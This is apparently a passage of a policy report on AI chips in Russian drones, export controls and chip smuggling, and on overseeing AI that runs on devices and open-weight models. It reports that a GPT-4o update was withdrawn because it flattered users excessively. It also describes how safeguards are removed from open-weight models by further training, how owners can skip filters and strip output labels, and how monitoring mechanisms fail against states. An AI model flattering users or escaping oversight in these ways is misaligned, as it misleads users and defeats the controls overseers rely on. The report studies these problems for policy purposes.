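Investigators have found small commercial AI computers in Russian drones in Ukraine. In 2023 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, reported an Nvidia Jetson TX2 in the Lancet-3 attack drone. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, reported that another attack drone, the V2U, contained a Chinese-made minicomputer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module and used AI to find targets. HUR serves one side in the war, and physical parts are better evidence than claims about how independently a drone chooses its targets.

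The TX2, released in 2017, has a TPP of about 21. The Orin NX, one of the faster small Orin modules, does about 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second without assumed zeros. This gives it a TPP of 400, a twelfth of the limit for chips outside data centres.

No sensible change to the cut-off would cover device chips such as the TX2. The image network ResNet-50 needs about 8.2 billion operations per picture, counting multiplications and additions separately. Running it on 30 pictures a second takes about 250 billion operations per second, or a TPP of 2. A limit low enough to cover the TX2 would also cover every recent flagship phone.

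The same modules are almost useless for large-scale training. An Orin NX has at most 16 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model with about a billion weights if nothing else used the space. At its full 8-bit speed, it would take about 2,000 years to do the arithmetic needed to train DeepSeek-V3. A drone needs only one module and a trained model, so a chip that costs a few hundred dollars can matter on a battlefield without helping anyone build a leading model.

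Other rules restrict these parts by destination. The United States requires a licence to send nearly any electronics to Russia or Belarus, whatever their speed, and its policy is to refuse most applications. Together with the EU, Britain and Japan, it keeps a list of 50 types of goods that Russia's weapons makers want most, with ordinary processors in the top tier. EU exporters of many such goods must also ban resale to Russia in their contracts. For China, US rules require a licence for many ordinary electronics if the exporter knows that the buyer is military. These rules cover device chips, but enforcing them means tracking cheap products that factories, laboratories and hobbyists buy legally in large numbers.

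### Smuggling and location checks

Data-centre chips are easier to track than drone modules, but the US government does not know how many of these chips have reached China illegally. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

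Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, denies that he believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, calls Huang's answers evasive and says the hearing failed in its most important purpose, which was to establish how many chips had gone to China. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers continued to supply it. McGuire sees a massive compliance failure, whether or not Nvidia knew of any diversion.

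The senators blamed the government as well as the company. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asking why the government had allowed Nvidia's sales. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

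One proposed remedy is to check where chips are. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number to sign with its secret key, as in remote attestation, and times the reply. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between them would take about 20 milliseconds. A quick reply to a server in Singapore therefore shows that the chip is not in China, provided nobody has copied the key. A slow reply is inconclusive because the network may be busy.

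The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require such a check on chips covered by 3A090 and on products containing them within six months of becoming law. It would leave out phones and the current Jetson modules. Huang says in his written statement that Nvidia has deployed technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company can stop it alone. Nvidia presented its fleet-monitoring software in December 2025 as optional for customers, so smugglers would presumably not install it.

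McGuire expects Congress to pass three other related measures by the end of 2026. The AI Overwatch Act would write the restrictions on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chip-making machines. McGuire also points to a gap in the current rules, which allow sales to Chinese companies inside the United States because those sales are not exports.

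### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

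Unlike 3A090, which sets a speed limit for chips, the draft controls technology. It reportedly focuses on models, agents and clusters, so it seems unlikely to stop sales of finished camera or car chips. It could still affect devices indirectly. If a Chinese phone maker installed a restricted model on phones it sold abroad, that might count as deploying the model overseas. Installing an open-weight model that anyone can already download should not raise the same problem.

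### Do the controls work?

The main argument for US controls is that they limit how much AI compute China has. Chinese companies owned only about 5 percent of the world's data-centre AI compute at the end of 2025. Controls are probably not the only cause of this low share, but they restrict both the chips China can buy and the machines it needs to make its own. A shortage of compute limits how many large experiments a developer can run and how many users or agents its models can serve.

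The effect on the models looks much smaller. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by roughly four to six months on several measures. Supporters of controls can answer that the lag would be even shorter with unlimited chips, or that smuggling and rented compute have weakened the rules. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

Opponents argue that restrictions give Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips, and that those sales fund better ones. A member of Congress raised an early version of this argument in comments to BIS on the 2022 rule, relaying a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that put US companies at a disadvantage. Huang argues that America is best served when the world builds its AI on American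 technology. Nvidia profits from that policy, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives.

Whether domestic chips can replace imports depends largely on manufacturing. Extra demand helps Huawei only if factories in China can make more advanced chips, and those factories still rely on foreign machines. If controls on the machines hold, Chinese buyers will mostly have to make do with less compute. If machines get past the controls, or Chinese toolmakers catch up, Nvidia's lost sales will have helped create a competitor. China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips well before 2022, so some substitution would have happened anyway.

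The critics are largely right that the controls change little for AI on devices. Chinese companies design chips for cars, cameras and robots, and can make many of them in older factories. This matters for one of the rule's stated aims, limiting high-tech surveillance. Axera's AX620A camera chip, which draws about a watt, has a TPP of 58. Controls on data-centre chips may slow the training of a better recognition model, but cameras can run the trained model on chips that 3A090 has never covered.

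## Oversight of AI that runs on devices

US export controls cover almost none of the chips in phones, cars and cameras, and rules on training mostly apply to developers. Overseeing AI on a device therefore means overseeing inference, or what people do with a finished model. A company that runs a model on its own servers does much of this oversight itself. When the model runs on a device, the maker and regulators are each responsible for part of the oversight, and nobody is responsible for the rest.

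### What a provider loses

A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of what people ask. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's cloud service keeps requests and answers for 60 days when customers use certain powerful models. The company can also close a customer's account, run a separate filter over each answer before sending it, and withdraw the model, as Anthropic did within hours of the US government's order on Fable 5.

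Records matter most for detecting misuse that no single request reveals. Someone who splits a harmful plan into 50 innocent-looking questions may get past a filter, but the provider can still notice the pattern in its records. If the model runs on the person's own laptop, nobody else sees the questions.

A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the power to correct a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users excessively. OpenAI could not do the same with GPT-OSS-120B, which has more than 3 million downloads a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

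A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that tendency when its weights are copied, but a fairly small amount of further training can remove it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have altered thousands of open-weight models specifically to disable safeguards.

### Twenty ways to oversee inference

Ansari, who also reviewed hardware mechanisms, sorts methods of overseeing inference into 20 mechanisms. Six monitor what a model is doing, seven verify claims about it and seven enforce limits. Fifteen are based on technology that at least one large provider already uses commercially. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed on five.

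The evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documentation, so the ratings describe commercial services. Ansari treats models on people's own machines as a limit on what the mechanisms cover and does not rate them separately. The table shows what would happen to the main mechanisms on those machines.

| Mechanism | Model on a locked device | Open weights on the owner's own computer |
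|---|---|---|
| Tracing requests to an identified customer | Needs a server | Needs a server |
| Restricting which country the model runs in | Needs a server | Needs a server |
| Output filter | Works | Owner can leave it out |
| Limit on the number of requests | Works | Owner can leave it out |
| Limits on an agent's tools and actions | Works | Owner can leave them out |
| Off-switch | Works once the device connects | Owner can leave it out |
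| Proof of which model is running | Works for models the supplier installs | Owner can decline to give it |
| Published tests of what the model can do | Works | Works for the original weights, but not for altered copies |

Google's Gemini Nano already has a filter and a request limit on the phone itself. Both last only as long as the phone's software lock holds. If someone exploits a flaw to run their own software, the phone then belongs in the right-hand column.

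Even on a server, a mechanism in commercial use may not stop a determined opponent. Ansari rates each of the 20 mechanisms against 12 kinds of adversary, defined by three levels of resources and four roles. Thirteen are adequate against a user with few resources, but none is adequate against a state that operates the model itself. This is mainly because the state can run the model on its own machines, where no provider keeps records or filters its use. Once a model fits on a laptop, people can run it privately without a state's resources.

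Ansari suggests falling back on oversight of the chips. That could work when a very large open-weight model runs on data-centre GPUs. It is much less promising for laptops and phones, because the proposed hardware mechanisms are designed for data-centre chips.

### Weights, chips and app stores

The earliest chance to prevent misuse on devices comes when the developer decides whether to publish a model's weights. This is also the last chance that the developer fully controls. After publication, the chip maker can do little alone, because an NPU multiplies the same kinds of tables of numbers whether a model is sharpening a photograph or writing malicious software, and the purpose can't reliably be inferred from the arithmetic. The chip maker mainly helps by providing the secret keys that let a device maker lock the system and prove what software it is running.

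Device makers control the models they supply, but not the models their customers add. App stores can reject an app whose stated purpose is harmful, such as making fake nude pictures of real people, but a general-purpose app can load model weights that the store has never checked.

A lock also doesn't make a model reliable. In the 71 papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, about a third of the research on attacks concerned inputs altered to fool a model, but none of the research on defences addressed them. A locked camera can run the software its maker approved and still misread what is in front of it, so approval has to cover how the whole product behaves.

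### AI in regulated products

Cars, medical devices and industrial machines had to meet safety laws long before they contained AI. The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including risk management, good training data, record-keeping and human oversight. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation delayed the duties by one year for AI in products.

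| AI system | Main EU law | When the AI Act's high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Software for hiring and other listed uses | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device | Medical-device law and the AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Factory robot | Machinery Regulation | Not directly, but machinery law must include similar duties by 2 August 2028 |
| Driver-assistance system | Vehicle approval law | Not directly, but new vehicle rules must take them into account |
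| General model on a personal computer | No product approval | Only if someone puts it to a listed use |

The delay will last longer for existing products. If a maker has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A medical device that first goes on sale in July 2028 could be exempt for years. This gives makers a reason to rush products out before the deadline and then avoid major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

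### A driver-assistance system

A national authority, such as Germany's KBA, must approve a new type of car before the carmaker can sell it in the EU. UN Regulation 171 sets the main rules for systems that steer and brake while the driver supervises. The carmaker supplies a safety analysis and shows that the car detects when the driver stops paying attention. Inspectors audit the company's safety processes and test the car on a track and on public roads.

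Such tests can find common faults but are likely to miss rare ones. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once every million kilometres, a 10,000-kilometre test has a 99 percent chance of missing it. The carmaker must therefore keep monitoring the system after sale, notify the authority of serious safety events and report regularly on how the system performs.

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates to cars. It requires the carmaker to have an approved process for managing updates and to check whether each one affects anything the authority has approved. If an update does, the carmaker must get the approval extended before sending it to customers. A new AI model for changing lanes would probably need an extension, but a new map colour would not.

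In the United States, carmakers do not need advance approval for driver-assistance features. They certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the regulator can seek a recall later, as it did with Tesla's Autopilot. Carmakers must report certain serious crashes if driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact, and since June 2025 they have generally had five days to do so. The lack of advance approval lets new features reach drivers sooner, but the regulator may learn of a fault only after someone is hurt.

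### A medical device

A watch app that checks for an irregular heart rhythm is a medical device if its maker intends it to help with diagnosis. In the EU, most software of this kind needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation (often a private company) that a government designates to assess products. The maker has to supply clinical evidence, a risk analysis and a plan for monitoring the app after sale.

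The evidence holds only for the intended patients. Suppose the app detects 98 percent of people with the condition and wrongly flags 0.4 percent of everyone else. Among a million older people, 5 percent of whom have the condition, it would give 49,000 correct warnings and 3,800 false ones. Among a million young adults, 0.1 percent of whom have it, the same software on the same chip would give 980 correct warnings and about 4,000 false ones. It would be useful for the older group, but about four in five of its warnings to young adults would be wrong.

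The maker needs the notified body's agreement before it makes a significant change to the design or purpose. For a system that keeps learning after sale, the AI Act will allow changes that the maker planned in advance and that were part of the original assessment. The maker must report serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days, or within 10 if someone died or their health unexpectedly became much worse, or within two if there is a serious public health threat.

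Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) calls it unfortunate that medical devices, unlike machinery, remain directly under the AI Act. Still, device makers probably won't have to go through two separate approval procedures. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* explains that, under the Commission's proposal for the July changes, the AI assessment would follow the procedure in medical-device law.

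This arrangement may change, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed making medical-device law the main framework for these products, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has since backed a version of the wider reform that keeps most of the original proposal.

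### A factory robot

Suppose a robot arm slows down when a camera detects a person nearby. The camera's model is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. A second model on the robot, used only to check parts for scratches, would be a safety component only if its failure could endanger someone. The July changes narrowed the definition of a safety component to make this distinction clearer.

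The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. For most machines, the manufacturer carries out its own risk assessment, tests the safety functions, keeps the technical documents and declares that the machine complies. An independent notified body must examine safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. A manufacturer could argue that this wording excludes a model whose weights stay fixed after training, in which case no independent body would check the model before sale.

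*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French workplace-safety body EUROGIP, explains that a manufacturer should not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the Commission must write requirements similar to the Act's into machinery law. EUROGIP cautions that the protection this gives will depend on details the Commission has yet to settle.

A factory might change the robot after buying it, for example by retraining the camera's model on pictures of its own workers. If the change was not planned by the manufacturer and creates a new danger that calls for extra protection, the factory takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the part it changed and must assess the robot's safety again.

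If the arm injures someone, the employer reports the accident under national workplace law. The manufacturer must tell the authorities when it learns that its machine is dangerous. The new machinery rules must also reflect the AI Act's system for reporting serious incidents, which generally allows 15 days for a report.

### Security flaws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to another device or a network, including phones, laptops, factory robots and security cameras. Cars and medical devices are exempt because they have their own security rules.

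Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, including flaws in older products. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. From 11 December 2027, new products must have no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale, and manufacturers must provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter.

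The law should make locked devices harder to break into and help authorities learn about attacks sooner, but it deals with attacks on the product. A manufacturer may have to report the flaw if a criminal takes over a camera and changes its model, but there is nothing to report when a laptop's owner asks a model to write a fraudulent email, because the laptop is working as intended.

### Liability

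Liability law applies after harm happens, but the prospect of paying damages can make companies more careful beforehand. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect it introduced in an update, or for failing to supply a security update.

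This works better for a car or a robot than for a downloaded model, because a car or a robot has an identifiable manufacturer and usually leaves evidence of what went wrong. A victim of fraud may never learn who committed it, let alone which model the fraudster used. Even if the victim finds out, the fraud does not necessarily mean the model was defective. The directive also exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that gives away weights to attract paying customers might not qualify, so courts may have to decide which releases are exempt.

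The Commission proposed a second law to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, including harm from careless use, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. National courts will therefore apply their own negligence rules to much of what people do with general models.

### A general model on a personal computer

Someone who downloads an open-weight model to a laptop doesn't need approval to run it there. The laptop meets electrical and security rules, and the model's developer may have duties under the AI Act, which are heavier above the training-compute threshold. But no authority checks what the model can do on that laptop, and nobody has to report what happens when the owner uses it.

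Rules on how AI is used still apply when it runs on a device. From 2 December 2027, a company that turns a general model into a tool for ranking job applicants will have the duties of a provider of high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act, even if the model runs only on an office computer. Inspectors can ask the company for its records, and a rejected applicant can complain. The Act generally does not cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes, but criminal law still applies to them.

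A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 prohibits AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It is meant to cover both developers and users. A developer can break it without intending such use if the result was foreseeable and reproducible and the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. When people get around the safeguards, the developer must take reasonable corrective measures. The European Union says these depend partly on how the developer released the system. For open weights, they could include withdrawing the official download and publishing a safer version, but the developer can't repair every copy.

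Labelling has the same weakness. Providers of AI systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output as artificial. Those with systems already on sale before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that people running open-weight models can remove the marks.

### Testing weights before release

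Tse and colleagues recommend making developers of advanced open-weight models test them as an attacker would before publishing them. Testers assume that someone will remove the model's refusals, so they train a copy to be as capable as possible at the harmful task and measure the result, instead of recording whether the model refuses a dangerous request, as in an ordinary test. The paper cites evidence that the gap between a model with and without safeguards grows with model size, which is a reason to concentrate on the largest models before anyone compresses them for devices.

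Testers then have to decide how much danger is acceptable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one approach, which considers only the "marginal risk" that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other technology. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025 on questions about practical biology that could help someone make a weapon. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Other companies' open-weight models did about as well, so publishing this one seemed to add little risk.

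The same results are less reassuring in absolute terms, because the best models scored within five points of the estimate for human experts. Also, if a rule lets each release score two points more than the models already available, ten releases can raise scores by 20 points without any of them breaking the rule.

For devices, assessments of marginal risk should also consider who can use an ability and whether anyone can see them use it. By the time an ability fits on a phone, a larger open-weight model will usually have had it for months. The phone version may therefore add no new ability but make an existing one available to millions of people who could not run the larger model in private.

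Tse and colleagues propose a three-level system in which developers could publish low-risk models in full, restrict or delay models with moderate risk, and hold back any that cross a red line. These restrictions should apply to open-weight models at a lower level of ability than to closed ones, since there are fewer ways to limit the damage after release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also supports release in stages, with each decision based on concrete, testable criteria.

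Z.ai, which helped write the three-level framework, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. It first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then gave wider access through its servers, and published the weights after finishing its safety tests. The delay may have helped defenders prepare, but Epoch AI's Firefox test in October showed that the model could still do serious damage. Z.ai decided for itself when the model was safe enough, and it competes with companies that might release sooner.

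Removing dangerous material from the training data appears to be a more durable safeguard than teaching a finished model to refuse, because a model can't easily recover knowledge it never had. Tse and colleagues still consider this insufficient, since a user can supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

### Platforms and defences

Most people download open weights from a few websites, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope. Governments could require these sites to check who downloads the riskiest models and to remove versions made for abuse. That would stop some casual misuse, but anyone who has the file can upload it elsewhere, and Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on the original model often disappear from altered copies. Requirements for cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers look more useful, because those companies can keep records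 and close accounts. These requirements would cover the largest open-weight models best, since few people can run those at home.

Another answer is to defend against the harm itself, which doesn't depend on finding the model. A company that makes synthetic DNA can refuse an order for part of a dangerous virus whether the customer designed it with a cloud model, a model on a laptop or a textbook. Software makers can deliver fixes faster, and banks can delay unusual payments. Open-weight models can help too, since hospitals and small companies can run them privately to look for flaws in their own systems.

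Defences take time and money to build, and some countries have much weaker ones than others. Tse and colleagues argue that the acceptable level of risk depends on a society's ability to absorb harm. That is sensible for a service that a company can offer in only some countries. Published weights are available everywhere, so a developer who follows this advice would have to consider the countries least able to absorb harm.

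### The privacy objection

Governments could in theory require every device to report suspicious use of AI. Ansari compares checking the individual requests people send to a cloud model with surveillance of communications, and finds it unclear whether existing privacy laws would allow such checks. The privacy objection is stronger for personal devices, because many people choose local AI so that nobody else can see their medical questions, drafts or photographs.

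In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with known images of child abuse before uploading them to its cloud service. Security researchers objected that governments could make Apple search for other material, such as political images. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. Checking requests to a language model would be harder, because software would have to judge what people meant instead of matching known pictures.

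Errors would also be a serious problem. If a billion people each made 20 requests a day and the software wrongly reported one in a million, it would produce 20,000 false reports a day. Investigators would have to read private conversations to find out that most of them were harmless.

A filter can block an answer without reporting the person who asked. Gemini Nano's filter keeps no records, which protects privacy but prevents it from being used to spot patterns across requests. That trade-off seems reasonable for a phone's built-in model, which is weaker than the best cloud models.

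Neither approach would catch someone who runs an altered model on an unlocked computer. Reporting from phones would mostly monitor people who were not trying to avoid it. To monitor the others, a government would have to stop personal computers from running unapproved software. That would affect every programmer, researcher and hobbyist, and give whoever approved the software power over far more than AI.
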